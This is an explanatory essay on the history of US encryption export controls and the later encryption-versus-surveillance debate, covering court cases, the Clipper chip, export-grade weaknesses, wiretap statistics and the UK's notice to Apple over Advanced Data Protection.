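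Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the decision not to charge Zimmermann. MIT Press had printed PGP's source code in a typeface chosen so that a scanner could easily turn the pages back into a working program. If prosecutors had charged Zimmermann over the software, they would have had to either explain why the book was legal or try to ban it. The government never challenged the publisher. Nobody outside the grand jury knows whether this was the reason, and the case set no precedent because it never reached trial.

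### Three lawsuits over source code

Phil Karn, an engineer, wanted to test whether the State Department would treat a book and a disk differently. In February 1994 he asked whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several strong ciphers. The department said he could, because the book was in the public domain. He then asked about a floppy disk with the same code. The department ruled that the disk was a "defense article" and needed a licence.

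Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the federal district court in Washington assumed for the sake of argument that the code was protected speech. He upheld the rule anyway, because the government was concerned with what the disk could do, not the ideas on it. Karn objected that the same code was already available abroad. Richey replied that the President had judged the spread of encryption harmful, and he refused to second-guess that judgment, quoting the Supreme Court's 1948 statement that foreign policy decisions involve "large elements of prophecy."

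Richey also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn admitted that the printed code took more time and effort to use. Karn mocks this on his web page *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) as a belief that foreigners can't type. Richey was right that the rule created extra work, but only one person abroad had to type in the code. Once that person had posted it online, everybody else could copy it, and Karn writes that the code had been on foreign websites for years.

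Richey's ruling didn't last. In late 1996, while Karn's appeal was pending, President Clinton moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use rules. The appeals court sent the case back in January 1997 without deciding the constitutional question. In January 2000 new regulations made publicly available source code almost freely exportable. Karn had never won a ruling, but he thought he had got everything he wanted, so he let the court dismiss the case.

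Daniel Bernstein, who later designed Curve25519, brought the broadest challenge. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, which turned a hash function into a cipher. A hash function reduces a message of any length to a short fingerprint. People commonly use these fingerprints to check that nobody has altered a message, and the munitions list exempted tools for that purpose. Snuffle showed that turning an exempt tool into a controlled one took little work. The State Department told Bernstein that he would need a licence to export the program, his paper about it, and even his instructions in English, and he sued in 1995.

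The district court sided with Bernstein under both the old munitions rules and the new Commerce rules. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The government argued that source code differed from a recipe or a blueprint because it could control a machine. Judge Betty Fletcher answered that programmers also write it for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it much as economists use graphs. She added that the government would not be entitled to license speech just because computers would soon obey spoken commands.

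The ruling was mostly about the licensing system. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. Applications referred to the President had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. Fletcher held that the government could not use such rules to make scientists get permission before publishing. She stressed that the panel was not holding that all software is speech.

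Four months later the full court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) reports that the rehearing never happened. The government loosened its rules in 2000, and the case went back to the district court. Government lawyers promised not to enforce several of the remaining restrictions, and in 2003 the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) promised to return to court if officials changed their minds. People often cite the 1999 opinion as establishing that code is speech, but it has had no legal force since the court withdrew it.

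The ruling that still stands came in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, which counted as an export under the rules. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that he might not be allowed to admit foreign students to his class. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software.

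A district judge ruled against Junger, finding that source code is more functional than expressive. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court also said that national security can outweigh the right to publish if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it. The evidence did not settle whether the government could meet that test. The court sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new regulations, without ruling that the controls were illegal.

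None of these judges decided whether encryption belonged on the munitions list. Richey left that to the President, and the appeals courts in the other two cases ruled on free-speech questions. The executive branch moved encryption off the list.

### How strong was the case for control?

The agencies had a reason to support export controls even if, as critics often argued, serious adversaries could get strong encryption anyway. Most messages, including many that interest a spy agency, are sent in whatever form the phone or software produces by default. If exported products encrypt by default, careless targets get protection they would never have arranged for themselves.

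Even weak encryption hinders interception when many people use it. Diffie and Landau explain that an interception system has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. Suppose a link carries a million messages a day and the agency can store 20,000 of them. If 1 percent are encrypted, it can store all 10,000 and still have room for 10,000 readable messages that look interesting. If 30 percent are encrypted, it can store fewer than 7 percent of those 300,000 without knowing which ones matter, so it may miss an important message even if it could have broken the encryption.

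The agencies weakened their case by counting only one side's gains. A control that left a foreign army's messages readable could also leave a hospital's or an American company's messages readable to thieves and foreign spies. Fletcher made a similar point in the Ninth Circuit opinion, writing that people were sending credit card and bank account numbers over networks that offered little privacy.

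In its 1996 study, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a committee of the National Research Council accepted that the spread of encryption would make the work of the police and the intelligence agencies harder. But it argued that encryption also served law enforcement and national security by reducing economic espionage and protecting the networks the country depended on. It concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages.

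The agencies had long suggested that outsiders would agree with them if they could see the secret evidence. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances and received classified briefings, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without that material. The committee still wanted the government to relax export controls gradually rather than abolish them, starting by making products with 56-bit DES easy to export, so that the agencies would have time to adapt. It also recommended that no law restrict the use of encryption inside the United States.

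## Did export controls on encryption work?

Officials expected less from the controls than their critics often assumed. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of the study that recommended relaxing the controls, gives two purposes for them. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption, though senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually be able to read less foreign traffic whatever the rules were. The second was to learn what American companies were building and to influence it, since companies had to show the government their products to get a licence.

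The controls could therefore fail to keep an unbreakable cipher from a foreign army and still largely satisfy the NSA, if most foreign businesses went on sending readable messages for years. Even controls that worked could do too much harm, through lost sales or weaker protection for Americans. So it matters whether adversaries got strong encryption anyway, whether everyone else got it later than they otherwise would have, whether the agencies could still read what they wanted, and how much the controls hurt American companies and their customers.

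### From 40 bits to no limit

The State Department began to loosen its licensing rules in 1983, but the largest changes came between 1992 and 2000.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Companies can export mass-market software with 40-bit keys under the Commerce Department's easier rules |
| November 1996 | President Clinton moves most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department |
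| January 1997 | Companies can export 56-bit DES for two years if they promise to develop "key recovery" |
| September 1998 | Companies can export 56-bit products without that promise |
| December 1998 | Wassenaar states agree not to control mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits |
| January 2000 | Companies can export retail products with keys of any length after one government review |
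| July 2000 | The United States drops licences for exports to the European Union and nine other countries |

The 1992 rule came from a deal between the government and the software industry. It covered two ciphers from RSA Data Security and capped the accompanying public keys at 512 bits. The Council's committee could find no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. The limit soon looked too low. In 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, found a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. A few months later, an MIT student did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 computer.

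When commercial encryption moved to the Commerce Department in 1996, the State Department staff who had handled it moved too. Diffie and Landau write that this made people expect little real change. The administration then offered to allow 56-bit exports by companies that would develop key recovery, which lets someone other than the user obtain the key. It dropped that condition in September 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine had broken a 56-bit key. By then, customers abroad expected 128-bit keys.

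The Wassenaar agreement of December 1998 left encryption products of up to 64 bits uncontrolled, which presumably meant that governments ought to control stronger ones, as several had never done. This looked like an American victory, but each state applied the control list in its own way. A 1999 report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, a network through which the United States and its English-speaking allies intercepted commercial communications. European governments that had disagreed about encryption now agreed that they needed it, and in June 2000 the European Union announced an end to encryption export controls among its members and close trading partners.

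The administration also faced opposition in Congress. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, recount that 258 members of the House of Representatives, a majority, came to sponsor a bill to lift most of the limits. In September 1999, before the House could vote, the administration announced that it would lift most of them itself, while keeping the power to set them.

The regulations of January 2000 based export controls on the product and the customer instead of key length. A retail product was roughly one that a company sold widely and did not tailor to each buyer. Programmers could post freely available source code online if they notified the Commerce Department. Companies still needed a licence to sell many other products to foreign governments. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains that the department wanted to keep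 reviewing sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armies and "nations of concern."

This system is still in place in 2026, with many amendments. Strong encryption remains on the Commerce Department's dual-use list. Companies can export most commercial products under a standing exception, but some sales to foreign governments and embargoed countries still require a licence.

In eight years, the key length that officials would readily allow for export rose from 40 bits to 56 and 64, and then key length stopped mattering much. Encryption did the same job throughout, and Diffie and Landau attribute the change to outside circumstances. Online commerce had created a demand for security, and programmers in many countries were sharing source code openly. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software. Its makers had little reason to include strong encryption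 that they couldn't export, so a rule meant to help the military was costing it money.

### Foreign armies and foreign products

The controls did little to keep encryption from the governments that could do most with it. The Council's committee reported that some foreign targets already used ciphers that nobody could break in practice, and that major powers tended to make their own. Others could copy a program from the internet, as thousands did with PGP. An American company could also legally sell a foreign firm a product without encryption, along with its source code, and the firm could add encryption and sell the result from its own country. In 1996 RSA Data Security announced that it would help fund Chinese government scientists to write new encryption software. The committee thought this software might be stronger than anything the company could easily export.

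Critics of the controls also counted the encryption products available from other countries. The count mattered because a 1999 U.S. Senate bill would have let companies export a strong product once foreign products of the same strength were generally available. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, started a list in 1993 and had found 656 foreign products by December 1997. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, updated the list at George Washington University by asking on mailing lists, searching the web and reading trade magazines. In about a year and a half, the total had grown to 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167, about a fifth, used ciphers stronger than DES.

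Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of this work, and two of the five authors worked for a security company. The sponsorship is a reason to be cautious about the interpretation, but less so about the count of products, because the authors published the list.

The products' quality is harder to establish. Hoffman and colleagues bought or downloaded some of them and judged that foreign products were on average as good as American ones. The Council's committee read manuals and brochures from the earlier list and found serious defects. One British product accepted keys of a single character, and an Israeli one let users set the minimum length at zero. But the committee didn't think that American stand-alone products were better on average. An intelligence agency could probably read the messages of many people who bought such products, but a competent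 foreign army could choose one of the good ones.

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 survey and found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. The foreign total is lower than in 1999, but that doesn't show that foreign production shrank. Schneier and colleagues found very few of the 1999 products still on the market. According to Help Net Security's *Government-mandated crypto backdoors are pointless, says report*, 44 percent of the foreign products were free. Anybody who distrusts American encryption today has hundreds of alternatives, but we can't tell from a count made 16 years after the controls ended whether the controls encouraged foreigners to build them.

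Both surveys measure availability rather than use. The committee stressed that most encryption programs on the internet were separate security tools, which people found inconvenient and seldom used. The NSA might worry less about a thousand such tools than about one popular email program with encryption switched on.

### Weak by default

The strongest argument for the controls is that they could limit encryption by careless users, who encrypt only if their software does so by default. In the 1990s that software was largely American. US companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign maker. By licensing a fairly small number of American companies, officials could influence the software that most of the world's computer users got.

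Export controls could also affect the encryption Americans got, although no law limited encryption inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could build a strong version for the home market and a weak one for export, but it would then have to market and support both, and foreign customers would know they were getting the weaker one. Many companies sold one weak version everywhere instead.

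Netscape made two versions of its web browser. The boxed version, sold in North America, offered 128-bit encryption. The version on the internet had to use weaker encryption because foreigners could download it. Since downloading was easier, most American users had the weak version too. Microsoft planned to ship version 4 of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module. Americans could replace the module with a stronger one, but the committee expected many wouldn't. The FBI told the committee that export controls might well have slowed the sale of encryption products inside the United States.

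Diffie and Landau argue that by then officials valued the controls at least as much for their effect at home as for their effect abroad. They judge that the policy succeeded for forty of fifty years, a concession that carries some weight because both were prominent opponents of the controls. The Council's committee saw similar reasoning in the PGP investigation. On that reasoning, two copies of a good encryption program abroad could not plausibly threaten national security, but 20 million might, and the export law was the only tool officials had against a growing number of users.

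If the aim was to keep encryption rare, the controls may have worked for about a decade. Zimmermann showed in the early 1990s that one programmer could produce strong encryption for ordinary computers, but American companies couldn't freely export it until 2000.

But encryption would have been rare for some of that decade even without the controls. The committee noted that few people used it even in the United States, perhaps because few people cared about security. The controls had weakened products sold there too, so the years after 2000 provide a better comparison. Diffie and Landau, writing after the limits had been lifted, still described the protected share of the world's communications as "minuscule." They blamed the difficulty of building encryption into communication systems, and the fact that it brings little benefit until nearly everybody has it. Apple and Google did not announce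 encryption by default on their phones until 2014. The controls clearly held back companies like Netscape, which had a strong version ready, but they can't explain the choices of companies that had no plans to offer strong encryption.

### What the agencies could still read

Nobody outside the agencies can say how much intelligence the controls preserved. Supporters told the committee that a significant fraction of the traffic the United States intercepted was unencrypted. Successful controls would explain this, but so would general indifference to security.

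The NSA also learned a lot from licence applications. Exporters explained how their products worked and were more likely than foreign companies to hand over source code. But whenever the controls drove a buyer to a foreign supplier, the NSA lost a chance to inspect the product and influence its design. The committee also warned that a foreign government might persuade its own companies to sell weak encryption to American firms.

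Under the 2000 regulations, the agencies gave up on individuals and small companies but kept some control over the sales that seem to have mattered most to them. According to Diffie and Landau, national communications systems were the main targets of American interception. The regulations did not count products for protecting large communications networks as retail, and they kept sales to governments under closer control. This was a better outcome for the agencies than the word "capitulation," which Diffie and Landau use, might suggest.

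### What the controls cost

Companies said that the controls were losing them business, and their trade groups produced most of the estimates.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association survey, cited by the Software Publishers Association | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Revenue at risk | $6–9 billion |
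| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Encryption sales at risk in the year 2000 | $3–6 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Sales of associated computer systems at risk in 2000 | $30–60 billion |
| Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, 1998 | Losses over five years | $35–95 billion |

The highest estimate for a single year is more than 300 times the lowest. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It put the minimum at a few hundred million dollars a year and expected that to grow.

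Much of the spread in estimates of lost sales comes from differences in what they count. Suppose a bank rejects a $500 office program because its encryption is too weak, and the encryption accounts for $10 of the price. The seller's loss from the controls is either $10 or $500, depending on whether the bank would otherwise have bought the program. If the bank never contacts an American company, nobody records a lost sale, and the bank's reason might have been price rather than encryption.

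The government's evidence had its own bias. Officials said they approved nearly all applications and decided them within days or weeks. Companies replied that they had not applied when officials had already told them a product would be rejected. The official figures also left out the months of negotiation before a formal application. Some companies would talk to the committee only in confidence because they feared hurting their next application.

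One case shows how a small weakness in encryption could lose a large market. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. A 1998 report by a presidential advisory subcommittee, which Hoffman and colleagues reprint, put Brokat's share of the European internet banking market at 50 percent. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so most of the business American companies missed was in other software. However, a group critical of the controls chose this example, and American companies still dominated the world software market.

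The harm to security is even harder to measure. One multinational told the Council's committee about a break-in at a customer support office in China, where intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but American software with strong encryption was hard to get there because a Chinese company owned the site. The controls also hampered tools officials had meant to exempt. Kerberos checks users' identities, but it could also encrypt their messages. To avoid trouble, most sites that distributed it removed all its cryptographic code, including the part that checked identities.

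### Export-grade keys in 2015

Many web servers continued to support weak encryption after 2000, when the export rules no longer required it. When a browser makes a secure connection to a website, the two first agree on a cipher and a key. In the 1990s, engineers had added "export-grade" options to web software to comply with the controls. One of these used 512-bit RSA keys, the limit from the 1992 deal.

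In March 2015 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues at INRIA revealed an attack called FREAK. According to Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), an attacker could intercept a connection and force the browser and server to use weak encryption. The attacker changed the browser's request so that the server sent an export-grade key. A modern browser should have rejected a key it had not requested, but Feisty Duck explains that a bug made many accept it. The attacker could then factor the 512-bit key in a few hours, for as little as $100, and read or alter the traffic. Some servers reused the same supposedly short-lived key for a long time, so factoring it once could expose many connections.

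Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015), on the blog Cryptography Engineering, reports that 36.7 percent of the 14 million websites with browser-trusted certificates still supported the weak keys. They included the public websites of the White House and the NSA, and the page where the FBI collected tips. Fewer people were in danger than this suggests, because an attacker also needed a victim with a faulty browser and control of part of the network between the victim and the website. Threatpost (2016) reports that the share of servers supporting the weak keys had fallen below 10 percent by the following year.

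In May 2015 researchers announced Logjam, a similar attack on connections that used Diffie-Hellman key agreement. It exploited a flaw in the design of the web's encryption protocol, so even browsers that followed the protocol correctly could be vulnerable.

Kehl and colleagues attribute both problems directly to splitting encryption into domestic and export grades. The split did create the weak options, but engineers had 15 years to remove them. None of the estimates from the 1990s included this harm, which mostly affected people who had never bought an exported product.

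### Machines and published code

Export controls had a better record with machines. From 1949 the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom, the predecessor of Wassenaar, to keep computers and other strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Galeev and Sastry conclude in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that over 45 years "for all intents and purposes, it worked," despite a lot of smuggling. For example, in the early 1980s a Japanese company and a Norwegian one supplied the Soviet Union with computer controls for machine tools, which helped make its submarines quieter and harder to detect.

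Smuggled machines were scarce, so each one the allies kept out left the Soviet economy with one fewer. Soviet agencies bid against each other for them, and a truck factory, a military plant, the state tourist company and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer. The machines also needed upkeep, and the Japanese and Norwegian suppliers were still updating software at Soviet sites between 1982 and 1984.

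Software, such as the code on Karn's disk, is harder to control because a single copy abroad is enough to spread it. The Council's committee thought officials could control encryption hardware much like traditional weapons, but that software could cross a border over a telephone line, and the underlying methods could travel in a letter or in someone's head. CoCom's members also shared a common control list, whereas the United States controlled encryption more strictly than most of its allies, which largely exempted software on general sale.

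Encryption in commercial products was harder to control than machine tools but easier to control than published source code. Pirates could copy it as easily as any other software, but it was written by a few companies that had reputations and foreign sales to protect, so officials could bargain with Netscape and Microsoft much as they had with machine-tool makers. They had no similar leverage over volunteers who published source code. By the late 1990s, if an open-source operating system left the United States without encryption, foreign programmers could add it.

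## How did encryption become both a security requirement and a way to hide from surveillance?

Encryption became a security requirement because people moved their money, medical records and private conversations onto networks that thieves and foreign spies can reach. It also became a way to hide from surveillance because it shuts out everyone without the key, including police with a warrant. Both descriptions already applied in the early 1990s, when few people used encryption. Billions now use it, mostly without noticing, which has strengthened the case of both the agencies that recommend it and the police forces that complain about it.

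The US government anticipated the conflict between security and surveillance. While it was still restricting encryption exports, it tried to design encryption for Americans that would protect them from thieves but still give the police access.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, a microchip that manufacturers could put into telephones to encrypt calls. The NSA chose its cipher, Skipjack, and kept the design secret. Kehl and colleagues recount that a panel of outside experts reviewed Skipjack and estimated that it would take 36 years for the cost of breaking it by brute force to fall to what breaking DES cost at the time. Skipjack's keys had 80 bits, 24 more than DES keys. The panel assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months, so offsetting the 24 extra bits would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years.

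Unlike ordinary encryption, Clipper used key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government planned to split between NIST and the Treasury Department so that neither could listen to calls alone. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key. Each chip then sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, which contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with the permanent key. Police with a warrant and a recording of the call could read the serial number, collect both parts of the permanent key, unlock the temporary key and play the conversation.

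In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the encryption without giving police access. A receiving chip would not work without a valid LEAF, but it checked validity with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed. At about 38 milliseconds per try, this took 42 minutes on average, which was too slow for a phone call but practical for email. The message then had the full protection of Skipjack, and its LEAF was useless to investigators.

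Blaze's trick removed government access, the feature that set Clipper apart from other encryption, but it didn't help eavesdroppers. Criminals could avoid that access more easily by using a different program. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code whose keys the government held when programs like PGP were available.

The proposal had little support even before Blaze's discovery. NIST received 320 public comments on it, two of them favorable, and a CNN/Time poll in March 1994 found 80 percent of Americans opposed. The chips were expensive and came from a single supplier. Whitfield Diffie objected that Clipper would again require people to trust a third party with their keys, which public-key cryptography had made unnecessary. Foley describes industry leaders as supporters, and AT&T agreed to build Clipper phones, but AT&T also belonged to a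 group of 26 large computer companies that criticized the plan.

Clipper was voluntary, and officials hoped that the government's own bulk purchases would make it the standard. They were trying to settle the claim about who gains by engineering: everybody would get protection, and only criminals would lose their hiding place. That required criminals to buy the phones. (The chipmaker Nvidia would later cite Clipper when it argued against building remote controls into AI chips.)

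Congress dealt with ordinary wiretaps separately, in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which required phone companies to make sure that police with a court order could still tap digital networks. But a company did not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it had supplied the encryption and held the information needed to undo it. That exemption later mattered a great deal because it allowed companies to offer encryption to which they had no key.

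### From card payments to private messages

Online shopping gave ordinary people a need for encryption. In the mid-1990s, Netscape built a protocol called SSL into its browser to protect data traveling between a customer and a website. Kehl and colleagues credit SSL and similar tools with making online banking, bill payment and electronic medical records possible. Since 2004, the payment card industry has required merchants to encrypt card numbers sent over public networks.

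For years, many websites encrypted only the pages where customers typed a password or card number. That changed after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret agency documents. The Washington Post reported that October that the NSA was copying unencrypted data from the private links between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's. Kehl and colleagues write that trust in American technology companies fell sharply, and that several responded by encrypting more web traffic, phones and messages.

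In 2015, a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt began giving away the digital certificates that websites need for encryption. By its count, the share of web pages loaded over encrypted connections rose from 58 percent in June 2017 to 81 percent in February 2020. WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for its billion users in April 2016. None of these users had to find a security tool, install it or persuade their friends to do the same, requirements that had kept programs like PGP rare.

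### Protection from everyone except the company

An encrypted web connection protects data only on its way to the website, and many companies profit from the data that arrives. In a 2024 talk, *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, argued that the victory over encryption controls had helped these companies. In her account, strong encryption made people comfortable handing over card numbers and personal details, while the US government put few limits on how companies could use that information.

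Daniel Bernstein, who had sued over the export rules, replied the same year in a blog post, *The sins of the 90s*, calling this a puzzling claim about mass surveillance. The two disagree about cause, and the dates seem to favor Bernstein. Advertisers tracked people across websites in the 1990s over unencrypted connections. Facebook passed a billion monthly users in October 2012, before it made encrypted connections the default for everyone in 2013. Online shopping might have needed some encryption to get started, but many early customers used only 40-bit encryption.

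A narrower version of Whittaker's claim is easier to defend. The campaigners of the 1990s won protection against outsiders, and most of that protection stops at the company's server. Encryption protected shoppers from card thieves but gave them almost no protection from the shop itself. End-to-end encryption does limit what a messaging company can read, although the company can often still see who contacts whom and when.

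### Going dark

Police had little reason to object to encryption while mainly governments and banks used it. Foley notes that domestic law enforcement did not come up in the congressional hearings and public debate over cryptography in the early 1980s. By the 2010s the FBI had become the loudest American critic of strong encryption. Its officials called the problem "going dark", meaning they were losing the ability to read suspects' messages and phones even with a court order.

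The FBI's campaign grew after September 2014, when Apple and Google announced that they would encrypt phones by default. James Comey, the FBI's director, said this would "allow people to place themselves beyond the law". He objected to encryption to which no company holds the key. In June 2015 the White House told federal agencies to encrypt all their public websites, and a month later the Justice Department asked Congress to pay attention to the going-dark problem. These positions were compatible because investigators don't need to intercept traffic if the organization at the other end can hand over the data. The FBI could accept encrypted banking, for example, because a bank can still give investigators a customer's records.

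The best-known confrontation followed the shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, in which two attackers killed 14 people. The FBI had one attacker's iPhone but not its passcode. The phone slowed repeated guesses and might erase its data after ten wrong ones. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove these protections. Each guess would then take about 80 milliseconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take about 13 minutes. The passcode was weak, and the phone protected it mainly by limiting guesses.

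Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger other iPhones and that more demands would follow. In late March the government dropped the case because an outside firm had opened the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI's technical units had communicated poorly, and that one of their vendors was close to a solution when the government went to court. No higher court ruled on whether the government could compel Apple's help.

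The two sides also disagreed about what engineers could do. Comey told the Senate in December 2015 that access was "a business model question", not a technological one. His successor, Christopher Wray, suggested in 2018 that a country able to land people on the moon could build secure access for the police. Blaze compared this to concluding that the country could also put a man on the sun.

Police access is clearly possible, since Apple by default holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups and can give police the contents. Critics of the FBI have a stronger argument about risk, because a thief or a foreign government could steal any key that a company keeps for the police. Every customer bears that risk, whereas the benefit comes from the few whom the police investigate. Neither side had good figures for the risk, but there were some for the benefit.

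### How often encryption stops the police

In January 2018 Wray said that the FBI had failed to get into 7,775 devices in the previous financial year, more than half of those it had tried, despite having legal authority. In May the Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The FBI had counted the same phones several times because it had drawn on three separate databases. By the time of the report, officials had been using the inflated figure in speeches and testimony for months.

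The US courts' annual count of wiretaps that judges authorize for criminal investigations is better evidence. Prosecutors report whether investigators encountered encryption and whether they could read the messages anyway. The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016) used the then-latest count to argue that officials were exaggerating the problem, and the numbers were indeed very small. The table adds state and federal figures from that article, Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016), and the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* and its predecessor for 2024.

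| Year | Wiretaps authorized | Met encryption | Unreadable | Unreadable as share of all wiretaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

The number of unreadable wiretaps rose 44-fold in ten years. The Intercept was right about 2015, but anyone who used its figures to predict the next decade would have been badly wrong. The FBI overstated how many locked phones it had, but it was right about the direction of the trend.

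The last column probably understates the problem. Prosecutors filed no data on 329 of the 2025 wiretaps, and excluding those, the unreadable share is 35 percent. Investigators may also not request a wiretap when they know a suspect uses Signal. That could help explain why wiretaps fell by 58 percent over the decade, though other things clearly mattered too. The Drug Enforcement Administration's number, for example, dropped from 1,157 to 416 in a single year after the agency cleared a backlog of old cases.

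An "unreadable" wiretap may still have been useful. The courts don't publish how many of a suspect's messages were encrypted, and the same wiretap may have picked up ordinary calls. Arrests from wiretaps rose by 3 percent in 2025, to 5,633, even though there were 24 percent fewer wiretaps. The count of unreadable wiretaps also leaves out foreign-intelligence surveillance, searches of seized phones, and investigations in which police used informants or location records instead. It shows that encryption now often blocks one method of investigation, but not how many crimes go unsolved as a result.

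### Phones for criminals

Some companies sold encryption mainly to people who wanted to hide from the police. EncroChat, a network with about 60,000 users, charged around £1,500 for a modified phone and six months of service. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators installed malware on the phones and read messages for weeks before the company noticed. By June 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted more than 6,500 arrests worldwide.

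The investigators copied messages from the phones themselves instead of breaking the cipher. This was unusually rewarding because one operation exposed thousands of criminals and comparatively few other people. The FBI went further and secretly ran its own encrypted phone service, Anom, until June 2021. Criminal groups bought about 12,000 of its phones, and the police collected 27 million messages.

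Such operations work less well against ordinary apps. Police who put malicious software on every phone with WhatsApp would be spying on billions of people to find a few suspects. A criminal who moves from EncroChat to WhatsApp gets good encryption for free and no longer stands out.

### Opposite advice from one government

In late 2024 US officials revealed that Chinese government hackers, whom investigators called Salt Typhoon, had penetrated deep into American phone companies. According to The Record, the hackers could access the phone data, messages and calls of about 150 senior officials. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that the hackers had also copied some information that American police had requested under court orders. CALEA had required phone companies to make court-ordered surveillance possible, so the intrusion gave cryptographers a real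 example of what they had warned about.

In December CISA published advice for senior officials and politicians, though it said the advice applied to everyone. The first recommendation, quoted in Cooley's *Federal law enforcement recommends encrypted and ephemeral messaging* (2025), was to "use only end-to-end encrypted communications", with Signal as an example.

A few weeks earlier, CISA's Jeff Greene had told reporters that "encryption is your friend". The Intercept (2024) reports that an FBI official on the same call recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the FBI's term for encryption that a company can undo when a court orders it to. Signal cannot undo its encryption, so the app that CISA recommended to officials had a design that the FBI regarded as a problem.

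The agencies disagreed about the overall balance, not about how encryption works. CISA's job is to prevent intrusions, while the FBI, which also hunts foreign hackers, depends on evidence for prosecutions. Similar splits had appeared before. In January 2016, a month before the FBI's court order against Apple, the NSA's director, Michael Rogers, called encryption "foundational to the future". A year earlier, Kehl and colleagues had counted the NSA among the supporters of Comey's position. Foley suggests the change came partly because the NSA had turned from public lobbying to covert methods of getting data, which would mean it lost less as encryption spread.

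### The UK's order to Apple

The British government contradicted itself over one encryption feature. Advanced Data Protection is an optional iCloud setting that keeps the encryption keys for most of a customer's backups and photos on the customer's own devices. In October 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, recommended it to lawyers who might be targets for hackers. Within months, the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read iCloud accounts. The advice to lawyers had disappeared from the government's website by March 2025.

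The order was a "technical capability notice" under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Apple withdrew the setting from British customers in February 2025 instead of building a way in, and challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) relays press reports that the government withdrew the first notice and issued a second, believed to apply only to UK users.

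For almost two years the government refused to confirm that any notice existed. On November 19, 2026, the tribunal ruled that confirming it would not harm national security (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The judges remarked that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. New customers in the UK still cannot turn the setting on.

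After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police. Apple says it has never built a back door and never will. Apple can read ordinary iCloud backups, so the government sees the new setting as taking away access that the police already had. But Apple has no key for customers who have turned the setting on, and it would have to create a weakness to get one.

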